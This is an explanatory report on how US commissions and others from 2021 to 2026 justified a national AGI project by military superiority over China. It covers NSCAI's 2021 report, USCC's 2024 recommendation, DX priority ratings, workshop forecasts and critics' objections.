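# Military-superiority rationales in proposals for a national AGI project

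## What is a national AGI project, and what does it mean to justify one by military superiority?

A national AGI project is a program that a government directs or funds to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The work could happen in state laboratories or in companies under contract. Between 2023 and 2025, a US congressional commission and several people from leading AI companies argued that the United States should build AGI, or something more powerful, before China does, because whoever builds it first will hold a decisive military advantage. This argument is the military-superiority rationale, one of several reasons people have given for putting AGI in the hands of a state. The choice of reason may shape what the project builds. The United States had announced no such project by early December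 2026, so any claim about what one would build is an inference.

### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as a system about as capable as people at the vast majority of intellectual tasks, such as a drop-in replacement for any remote worker. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* has a stricter definition, under which the system must do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the relevant experts. The organizers of a 2025 forecasting workshop, reported in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, thought many definitions too vague to forecast. They chose a narrower target called AIR-10, a system that makes a leading team's research on AI algorithms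 go ten times faster.

These differences affect which policies people favor. Defining AGI as a technology whose first owner wins leads almost directly to support for a crash program. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises they ran for the research organization RAND on how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would confer a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual processes.

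Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, gave two reasons why AGI tends to lead to superintelligence. A machine that reasons at human level would still have a computer's speed and memory, so it would start out superhuman at many things. It might then improve its own design, with each version building a better one, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion.

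In Washington, "superintelligence" has had a second meaning since September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The government site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence", but it uses the phrase for AI of any strength, including what schoolchildren use in a national competition. The proposals of 2023 to 2025 predate the order and use the word in its older sense.

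A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals could not resist its holder militarily. Some authors call it "decisive military advantage" and others "decisive strategic advantage". Barnett and Scher describe it as a position from which one actor could achieve world domination, with nobody able to mount an effective challenge. The advantage might come from technology or economic strength, but its holder could shut down competing AI projects and perhaps force other nations into an order led by the United States. Better drones or faster intelligence analysis would fall well short of that. Even superintelligence might not be enough, since Barnett and Scher list a failure to overcome nuclear deterrence among the ways a national AGI project could fall short of its goal.

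A default deliverable is a product that a program makes first and funds without special argument, because its founding purpose calls for it. In a vaccine program that product is a vaccine, and a manager who wanted to spend the money on a telescope would have to justify it. Weapons drift is a gradual shift of a research program's money, staff and goals from other purposes toward weapons and intelligence uses. A program founded for military superiority could produce weapons from its first year without drifting.

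### The forms a project could take

The workshop's organizers used a strict two-part test for whether a project is government-led. The government must decide whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and it must acquire the finished model, so that it controls how the model is used. A project would fail this test if the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but the company finished the model and kept it. A project would also fail if a law made companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model, because the companies would still have led the development.

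A state laboratory could carry out the whole project itself. The Department of Energy already owns laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore, which a private partner operates. Workshop participants thought a project run this way was unlikely, since government laboratories lag well behind industry in computing power and especially in talent. The state could close the gap by nationalizing a company and moving its staff and unfinished model into a laboratory.

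The government could instead merge the leading companies' AGI work into one project under contract, while the companies remained nominally private. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sketched a legal route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defense. The act also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. The government might use this power to direct computing resources to its own project, leaving nobody else able to train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

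A looser public-private consortium would leave the companies separate while the government coordinated them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a version that includes US allies and lets companies profit from the result, as the most likely way to get their willing participation. But Barnett and Scher suggest that a partnership formed to keep a US lead could become full nationalization if the government decided it wanted a decisive advantage.

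Eleven people took part in the forecasting workshop, six of them professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. On average they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10 system, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. They divided the 34% among five forms:

| Form | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
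|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs, merged or separate | 14% | The government need not pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One private contractor | 9% | AI companies already want to build the system | Congress would have to fund the contract |
| State laboratory from start to finish | 4% | The state could ban private AGI research and hire the talent | State laboratories trail industry |
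| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for decisive action | Staff might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | An adversary's breakthrough could call for a quick response | Companies are trying to build it anyway |

The participants' 90% confidence intervals ran, on average, from 11% to 61%, so the figures are more useful for ranking the forms than as precise estimates. Among the 35 past US innovations that the organizers compiled, the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI developments. A forecaster's answer therefore depends a good deal on whether they compare AGI to megaprojects or to earlier AI developments.

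A definition can also include the project's size. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) considered a project that the government starts, that pools private computing power, and that spends a share of GDP comparable to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at their peaks. Setting politics aside, they estimated in July 2025 that such a project could complete a training run about 10,000 times the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by the end of 2027.

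The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes it as a classified, military-led effort with a single use. People who propose a national AGI project cite it because it combined enormous funding with strategic urgency, at a time when American leaders feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first.

The comparison assumes that more money would produce AGI sooner. Levin and Maas pointed out that this is true only once researchers have divided a problem into parts that many people can work on at once. They argued that if the United States had put 40% of its GDP into military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. The US government has misjudged this before. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA, the Department of Defense's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on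 its Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency was pursuing what Levin and Maas say people would now call AGI, but it had a very primitive idea of what that would take.

### Five reasons for a state project

A national AGI project justified by military superiority succeeds by putting the United States ahead of a rival, so it could make great technical progress and still fail if China made more. Four other reasons for a state project set different goals.

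One reason for a national project is safety. If AI might escape its makers' control, a single supervised project could be less dangerous than several companies racing one another. Barnett and Scher see an advantage in a US national project's ability to impose safeguards centrally, but they still rate its risk of loss of control as high and call the strategy reckless. A project whose purpose was safety would have to be willing to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends risk thresholds beyond which work must halt, and a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of new models. A project founded on beating China seems much less likely to accept a long halt while China carried on.

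Security against theft looks closer to the military rationale, because the thief proposers worry about is often a rival state. A spy could copy a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights unless the government helps. But guarded data centers and vetted staff would address this worry without anyone having to build something for use against an enemy.

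Some advocates argue for democratic control, and care mainly about who commands the technology at home. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, uses military language, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction, but the danger he describes is that American oligarchs threaten readers' jobs, freedom and lives. A milder form of public ownership came up in June 2026, when President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, took this as an endorsement of Senator Bernie Sanders's logic.

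The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy program that connects AI systems with the national laboratories' supercomputers. Its official purpose is scientific and economic benefit, and its stated goal is to double scientific productivity within ten years. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects by July 2026. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), however, attributes the mission's priorities to national security and industrial competitiveness rather than to the scientific community.

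Opponents of state control tend to group such reasons together. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, lists safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing as the usual justifications. Opponents have a point, since a single proposal can rest on several of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, for example, argues that an allied partnership would be safer than a unilateral US project and less open to misuse, in ways that also serve US national security. It also argues that the partnership would be more democratic. The public never debated the atomic bomb, but the paper predicts extensive debate in several countries over a program this large and expensive, with allies and investors insisting on a share of the benefits. When a proposal combines reasons like this, it is hard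 to tell which comes first until two of them conflict, as they would if a pause for safety meant giving up a lead.

### From 2021 to December 2026

Two existing US programs could be mistaken for a national AGI project. The Genesis Mission has the laboratories for one and invites comparison with the Manhattan Project, but its stated goal is faster science. The Super Intelligence Force has a name that suggests an AGI project, but according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is a task force that coordinates federal work on AI and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

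- March 2021: The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, publishes its final report.
- October 2023: President Biden orders developers of the largest AI models to report safety tests to the government.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urges Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.
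- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- July 2025: Trump signs orders to speed up data center permits and promote exports of American AI.
- November 2025: The Genesis Mission begins.
- June 2026: Trump raises the idea of government stakes in AI companies.
- July 2026: Federal commitments to the Genesis Mission pass $5 billion.
- September 2026: Trump orders agencies to call AI "super intelligence".
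- October 2026: Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force.
- December 2026: The government has still announced no national AGI project.

The workshop participants also considered who would control a US project if one came about, and gave a 46% chance that it would be the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency rather than a civilian department. (A simple average of the organizers' historical cases gives 77%, a figure the participants did not see.) Four of them reasoned that a security agency would probably house the project because the government would want advanced AI mainly for national security. An opposing argument from the workshop was that the first AIR-10 system would probably not be military, and that the Department of Defense would more likely control a later one adapted to its own uses. The disagreement is about whether the reason for founding a program determines what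 it makes, a question much older than AI.

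## How did the National Security Commission on AI frame AI as a military contest with China?

Two years before the first of the AGI proposals, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) told Congress that the United States was competing with China over AI and was not ready to win. Congress had created the temporary, 15-member commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018. The American Institute of Physics named Representative Elise Stefanik, who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, as the key lawmaker behind it.

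Congress asked the commission how to advance AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, the law also listed national competitiveness, international cooperation, ethics and the risks of military use as subjects to study. Despite this wider list, Congress had assumed that AI was a matter of national security before the commissioners began their work.

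Members of Congress chose most of the commissioners. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) objected that they would appoint 12 of the 15 members of a commission that the law called part of the executive branch. The secretaries of defense and commerce picked the others, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Inside Defense reported that the commission would also include executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, former security officials, and academics. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked government departments for lending the commission civilian and military staff.

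### The argument of the final report

The commissioners unanimously approved their final report on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). NSCAI's *Final Report* argued that a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, military or civilian. It warned that China had the talent and ambition to overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. It also warned that American technological predominance, which the commissioners considered the backbone of the country's economic and military power, was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, concluded that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

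If technological leadership is the source of both wealth and military strength, almost any policy can be treated as security policy. For instance, the commission wanted the government to make patents and other intellectual property a national security priority, and it wanted a new National Defense Education Act to fund thousands of fellowships.

Part I of the report, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats and how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should respond. The commissioners expected cyberattacks, disinformation, drone swarms and missile attacks to move at machine speed, too fast for people to keep up without AI, so they argued that the government had to adopt it quickly. This defensive argument also leads to offensive equipment. The report's chapter *AI and Warfare* explains that targeting data usually passes from a sensor through a series of people to a platform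 that can shoot. The commissioners wanted AI to automate some of these steps so that US forces could find and hit targets faster.

The commission set a 2025 deadline for the Department of Defense to be "AI-ready", meaning that its personnel would have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. By the end of 2021, the department was to have performance goals for AI and a design for one network that every military service could use, and to stop funding systems ill-suited to AI-enabled warfare. The intelligence agencies also had a 2025 deadline, and the commissioners thought intelligence would benefit from AI more than any other national security mission.

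Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers the economy and the research base. The commissioners proposed a White House council on technology led by the vice president, easier immigration for highly skilled workers, and export controls coordinated with allies. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

The figure for defense research comes from Peterson (2021), *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, and Marine Corps Times (2021) reported the same number. The other main sums come from the commission's text.

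| Purpose | Proposed federal spending | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Non-defense AI research | $32 billion a year | 2026 |
| Defense AI research | $8 billion a year, up from about $1.5 billion | 2025 |
| Domestic chip manufacturing | Perhaps $35 billion | None given |

The two research targets total $40 billion a year. Schmidt and Work used the same figure and called it a "modest down payment". They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years and compared the effort to Eisenhower's interstate highways.

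Four-fifths of the research money the commission proposed was for civilian work. Much of it would have gone to a new National Technology Foundation, which Peterson reported would have a budget of $20 billion by 2026 for AI and other critical technologies. MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding* lists the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and NASA among the other recipients. Because the commission saw AI as a contest with a military rival, its mostly civilian proposal is some evidence that a military rationale doesn't have to produce a military budget.

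But Congress did not provide the civilian money. The commission planned to double non-defense funding every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025. The actual figure was roughly $3.3 billion, according to *Innovation Lightbulb* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In May 2024, the Senate AI Working Group was still urging Congress to reach the commission's target of $32 billion a year as soon as possible, in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

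### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they judged that such weapons can comply with international humanitarian law if they are well designed and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. They thought the Department of Defense's existing procedures were good enough to ensure this, and saw little evidence that US competitors had anything as rigorous. They also thought arms control for AI weapons could not be verified with the technology of the time. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reported their argument that a treaty would deny the United States and its allies the benefits of these weapons. Human rights and arms control groups replied that nobody could trust fully autonomous weapons to obey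 the laws of war.

Much of this dispute is about what it means for a person to authorize a weapon. The legal publication Just Security pointed out that autonomous weapons select and strike targets without human intervention, so the user does not choose a specific target. A commander could therefore give the authorization the commissioners required without knowing exactly what the attack would hit. Just Security thought the commissioners should have examined more closely what this unpredictability means for civilians.

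The commissioners were stricter about nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorize a nuclear launch, and to press Russia and China to make the same commitment. AI could still help with early warning. Nobody could verify such promises, but the commissioners thought they would be stabilizing anyway. A country confident that its rivals are not automating their nuclear command has less reason to automate its own.

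The commissioners also worried about escalation with conventional weapons. They thought unchecked global use of autonomous systems could start or widen a conflict that nobody intended, so they recommended a formal dialogue with China on the subject. China had resisted a strategic security dialogue for nearly a decade, but the commissioners saw signs that it was becoming interested in talks about military AI. They also wanted research into ways to verify future agreements, and into features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming the weapons.

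### What the commission did not propose

None of the recommendations in the report's executive summary calls for a national project to build AGI. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the report's technical introduction, lists "more general" AI among the frontiers of research for the next decade. It describes the systems of the time as having narrow and deep competencies, fundamentally different from human abilities. The commissioners mentioned systems that could write text almost indistinguishable from human prose, the large language models that companies would later try to develop into AGI. But they said the future of AI was difficult to forecast, and their proposed strategy did not depend on a machine that could do everything a person can.

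The commissioners also rejected the comparison with the race to the moon, which proposals for an AGI project often rely on, because AI was not a single breakthrough. They expected military advantage to come from data, algorithms, networks, weapons and ways of operating, rather than from one new weapon. These take years to build up, and a country could not acquire them by finishing one training run. The commissioners feared that the U.S. armed forces could lose their technical edge within a decade, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage.

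Schmidt and Work's research plan was also close to the opposite of a centralized project. They worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would have the resources for the biggest breakthroughs, so they proposed spreading those resources through shared cloud computing, open training data, regional clusters of companies and tripling the number of national AI research institutes.

One sentence in the report's conclusion points toward the later proposals. It says that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages." The commissioners gave this as a reason to act quickly across the whole economy, but someone who believed that a single system would bring most of the advantage could use it to argue for a crash program.

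### Objections and replies

In the first public fight over the commission, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued it in 2019, complaining that it had worked "almost entirely in secret". A federal court ruled that December that the commission had to release documents on request, and in June 2020 that it also had to hold open meetings, as Lawfare reported. The government's lawyers had argued that one body could not be subject to both requirements. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the judge held that it could, and compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with two faces.

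The commissioners described themselves as committed to transparency. In the NSCAI preface, they counted five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages of released material and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. They did not mention EPIC's lawsuit there. When EPIC (2021) announced a settlement that July, it credited its court victories with forcing the commission to meet in public. The commission became fairly open, but its totals do not show how much it would have released without a court order.

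Critics also objected to the commissioners' financial interests. EPIC pointed out that Google, Oracle and Amazon, which regularly compete for defense contracts, had executives on a commission that advised the government on AI spending. In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the secretary of defense about Schmidt. Companies he had invested in had received multimillion-dollar defense contracts, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2022), and Warren complained about the lack of public disclosure. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that Schmidt had pursued personal and business connections with China's AI industry while warning policymakers about it. One of his trips to China came two weeks after the commission's interim report of November 2019. The organization he later founded to continue the commission's work declined to comment.

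Schmidt and Work presented the business members' experience as a strength. They wrote that these members were the most frustrated by slow progress in government because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI. That may well be true, and a financial interest in a conclusion does not make it false. But it does matter for the details of the commission's recommendations, which included federal money for cloud computing, a service that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all sell.

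A deeper objection is that treating AI as a contest could help create one. If Chinese leaders read an American plan to win as a threat, they may spend more on military AI, which would then seem to confirm the warning. The commissioners partly answered this in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense (2019). They wrote that they were "not glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare", but that their rivals' choices meant the United States also had to look at AI through a military lens. This explains why the United States might respond to China, but not how China might respond in turn, which the commissioners did consider when they discussed nuclear command. On AI as a whole, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we should embrace the AI competition", though they wanted countries to race together on work such as discovering vaccines.

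The Future of Life Institute (2020) and other AI safety groups had agreed with the commission that AI could transform national security, but urged it to think well beyond traditional strategic concerns. The commissioners partly did so by counting pandemics and climate change as security problems. Inside Defense nevertheless found that the final report framed most of its recommendations in terms of competition with China.

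### What became law, and who carried the argument on

Before the commission's final report came out, Congress put several of its interim recommendations into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. That act also contained a National AI Initiative Act and the CHIPS for America Act, as Thomas reported for the American Institute of Physics, though supporters of the chip programs were still seeking funding for them in March 2021. The next year's defense act required the secretary of defense to tell Congress whether the department intended to carry out each of the commission's recommendations, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

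The commission probably influenced how people in Washington talked about AI more than it influenced the research budget. Safra Catz, Oracle's chief executive and a commissioner, said in 2021 that the members meant the report as a wake-up call. *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), a profile of Schmidt, found that many in Washington thought it had been one.

Some of the commissioners soon held positions that let them continue the commission's work. Jason Matheny held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021, the month of the final report, until June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). After the commission closed, Schmidt, Work and Yll Bajraktari, its executive director, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). In a paper on AI research, SCSP (2024) still cited the commission's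 report.

Schmidt did not extend the argument to a national AGI project. In 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper warning against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. By then another congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project-like program for AGI.

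## What did the US-China commission recommend in 2024, and what would the project have made?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a 12-member body in the legislative branch. Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time lawmakers were debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved closer trade but wanted someone to keep watch on China and on the executive branch. The commissioners hold about six hearings a year and publish a report of about 800 pages. The law requires them to study how trade with China affects national security, so they started with a security question when they turned to AI, as the members of NSCAI did.

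The commissioners can only advise Congress, which is free to ignore them, and they have no money to spend on their proposals. But congressional leaders from both parties choose the members, so lawmakers do consider their advice. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, appointed Kuiken, who had been his national security adviser and had worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, appointed Leland Miller, who runs a company that collects data on the Chinese economy.

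In USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on November 19, the commissioners made 32 recommendations and picked out ten as the most important. In the first of the ten, they wanted Congress to create and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to AGI and acquire it. It came with two specific actions:

- Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the money to use it, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies.
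- Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project had national priority.

Congress usually provides money a year at a time. A multiyear contract makes it less risky for a company to build a data center that will take years to pay for itself.

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report as a whole, which also covered Taiwan, unsafe toys and tariffs. None of them disliked the AGI proposal enough to vote against everything else, but the vote is weaker evidence that all 12 were enthusiastic about it.

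### How a DX rating works

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System determines which orders a supplier must fill first when it cannot fill them all on time. It has two ratings, DO and DX. According to its list of DX programs (2022), the Department of Defense gives the vast majority of its contracts a DO rating, and only the secretary of defense can approve a DX rating.

Once the secretary has approved a program, its officials put the rating on their orders, and the priority applies at every level of the supply chain. A supplier has to rearrange its deliveries only if it can't meet all its delivery dates, in which case it must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated orders. DX orders rank equally with one another under the federal procurement rule, *Subpart 11.6*. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), an instruction to energy officials, explains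 that a supplier must honor a rated order even if this disrupts unrated orders it had already accepted.

Suppose a company can deliver 10,000 AI chips this quarter. A cloud provider ordered 10,000 months ago, the Army has since ordered 4,000 with a DO rating, and the AGI project now orders 8,000 with a DX rating. The project gets its 8,000, the Army gets 2,000, and the cloud provider gets none this quarter.

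The department's December 2022 list has 16 entries, including the Trident missile and its submarines, the Minuteman III missile and its Sentinel replacement, the B-2 bomber, missile defense, and the president's aircraft. Three entries have only a number, such as "Program 390". A version of the Navy's procurement rules, *Priorities and Allocations*, available in July 2026 still gave the rating to Trident and the presidential helicopters.

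These are specific programs, whereas "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover chips, memory, cooling equipment and transformers for much of the technology industry. The more orders carry a DX rating, the less priority it gives each of them. Inside Defense reported that Kenneth Krieg, then the under secretary of defense for acquisition, once removed the rating from more than a dozen weapon programs so that the most urgent ones could get what they needed.

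The DX rating would have had a limited effect on chip suppliers. An ordinary Department of Defense contract for AGI would probably have had a DO rating anyway, which already takes priority over any commercial order. The DX rating would have added priority over other military customers. It could also have let a cloud company working on the project take chips for it at the expense of the company's own commercial business. But a rating does not increase the total supply of chips, and a US rating does not legally bind the factories in Taiwan that make most of the advanced ones.

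Turbines and transformers are industrial goods, so a DX order for a data center could have taken priority over a utility's order. Electricity itself falls under the Department of Energy, which has its own priority powers, so the secretary of defense probably could not have put a data center first in line for grid power without that department's help. The Commerce Department, which runs the system for industrial goods, revised its list in July 2024 to show more clearly where other departments' authority begins (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation*, 2024).

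### What the project was for

The recommendation does not specify a product, user, safety condition, budget, deadline or lead agency. Two others among the commission's ten key recommendations were more specific. One gave the director of national intelligence 180 days to assess how well US agencies could detect Chinese preparations for war, and listed the stockpiles to examine. The other called for the Commerce Department to tell Congress about certain export licenses within 30 days.

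The commission also defined AGI too unclearly for a contractor to know when the job was done. It described systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive ..." and that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only equaled people at everything would meet the first part of the definition but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. The Washington Times (2024) and MeriTalk both quoted the definition with "usurp" in place of "surpass", so the commission seems to have corrected the word after publication but left the inconsistency.

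The commissioners wrote of "acquiring" AGI, which suggests the government would end up with the system. They did not say whether the government would control its development, so the project might not have counted as government-led under the forecasting workshop's test. The only job they gave the Department of Defense was to set the project's priority.

The military reasoning comes from the report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commissioners argued that whichever country leads in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor", particularly where being first brings an advantage, and will benefit economically for decades. They feared that rapid Chinese progress could weaken deterrence in the Pacific. They also wrote that China wanted military AI for autonomous vehicles and aircraft, data processing, decision-making and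 "cognitive warfare", which means influencing how an enemy thinks.

If the project had taken its products from this reasoning, it might well have made American versions of the same things. That is a guess, because none of the four requires AGI and the chapter gives economic leadership nearly as much weight as military power. The project could also have met its stated goal of "U.S. AGI leadership" by building a general model and leaving each department to find its own uses for it. The recommendation allowed either approach and gave officials no way to choose between them.

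The chapter's findings are also somewhat at odds with a crash program. The commissioners judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and its allies had the advantage in advanced chips. They considered China's "state-directed innovation system" one of its handicaps because of its inefficiencies. As an example of China's long history of techno-nationalism, they cited Project 596, the national program that gave it an atomic bomb in 1964. A Manhattan Project for AGI would be the same sort of program, unless its use of private contractors makes it different enough.

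### How the commissioners defended it

Kuiken thought that it did. He had proposed the idea to the other commissioners, and in February 2025 he and Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, discussed it with Axios. Kuiken said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, though the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. This is broadly true, but the Army owned the bombs that the Manhattan Project's contractors helped to make, and using contracts doesn't determine who would own an AGI or who could use it.

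Axios then asked about the risk of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way", which the country would have to confront. His preference for American democracy is a good answer to which government should control AGI, but it doesn't address Axios's question of whether any government could. If none can, it matters much less which country builds AGI first.

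Asked whether a race called for stronger regulation, Schriver said he thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to rules in this field, and that he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead. Neither man named a condition under which the project should slow down.

Kuiken argued that the United States should move first because coming second would leave it at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", as The Washington Times quoted him saying at a hearing on the report. This is weaker than claiming that China would gain a decisive advantage, since a country can be at a disadvantage for a long time and still be able to resist. But it does imply that the lead would never close, and Kuiken did not explain why the country that came second couldn't catch up.

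Schriver told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that surprised many Americans, and he found the timing "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tighter export controls.

### The criticism that the race had no evidence

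Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, published the most detailed criticism on the day the report came out. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". He had also given an opening statement at *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the USCC hearing behind the technology chapter. Lovely searched the 793-page report for support for Helberg's claim and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not answer his request for comment.

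Lovely also found mistakes that he thought revealed a lack of expertise. The report referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a closed model when it is a company. He noticed the contradiction in the definition of AGI too.

One reader replied that the technical slips didn't matter, because a person can know little about language models and still see that AGI would matter enormously. The reader also objected that Lovely had relied partly on a 2017 Chinese government plan, which reveals little about what Chinese leaders want now. Lovely answered that he did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, but he thought it telling that a commission with this mandate had looked for evidence of racing and had none to present.

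The reader is right about the product names. The definition of AGI is a more serious fault, since it was meant to set the goal of a wartime-scale effort. On the main point, Lovely has the stronger argument. The commissioners showed that China wanted to lead the world in AI and to use it in war, but neither is the same as racing to build AGI. Kuiken's advice to assume a surprise is the closest to a reply from the commission's side, although he wasn't answering Lovely. It is a reasonable rule for a cautious planner, but it would justify the project whatever China was doing, so it isn't evidence that China is racing.

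### What happened to the recommendation

Congress did not create the program. When Axios spoke to the two commissioners, lawmakers were mostly busy with a budget bill, and the commissioners were still presenting the report around Washington.

The commission's focus also shifted. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), approved by 12 members, made 28 recommendations, the top one being a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission repeated the argument about going first in its call for a national quantum technology program. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quoted the commissioners' view that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy.

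In March 2026, a commission working group repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) but described a different contest. In its account, China was releasing open models that anyone can download and using AI throughout its factories, which then produced data for better AI. The group warned that this could give China advantages even if US controls kept it from the best chips. By August, Kuiken was calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters interview.

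Schriver and Kuiken were chair and vice chair when the commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (USCC, 2026) that November. Stan (2026) reports in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* that the commissioners found China's military was still trying to get Nvidia's best chips and that the gap in computing power remained "substantial". They attributed the gap mostly to export controls. Two days later, the chairmen of two House committees published their own report on Chinese AI. Its first group of recommendations was titled "Build the American Alternative", meaning an alternative to the cheap Chinese models that US companies were adopting (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

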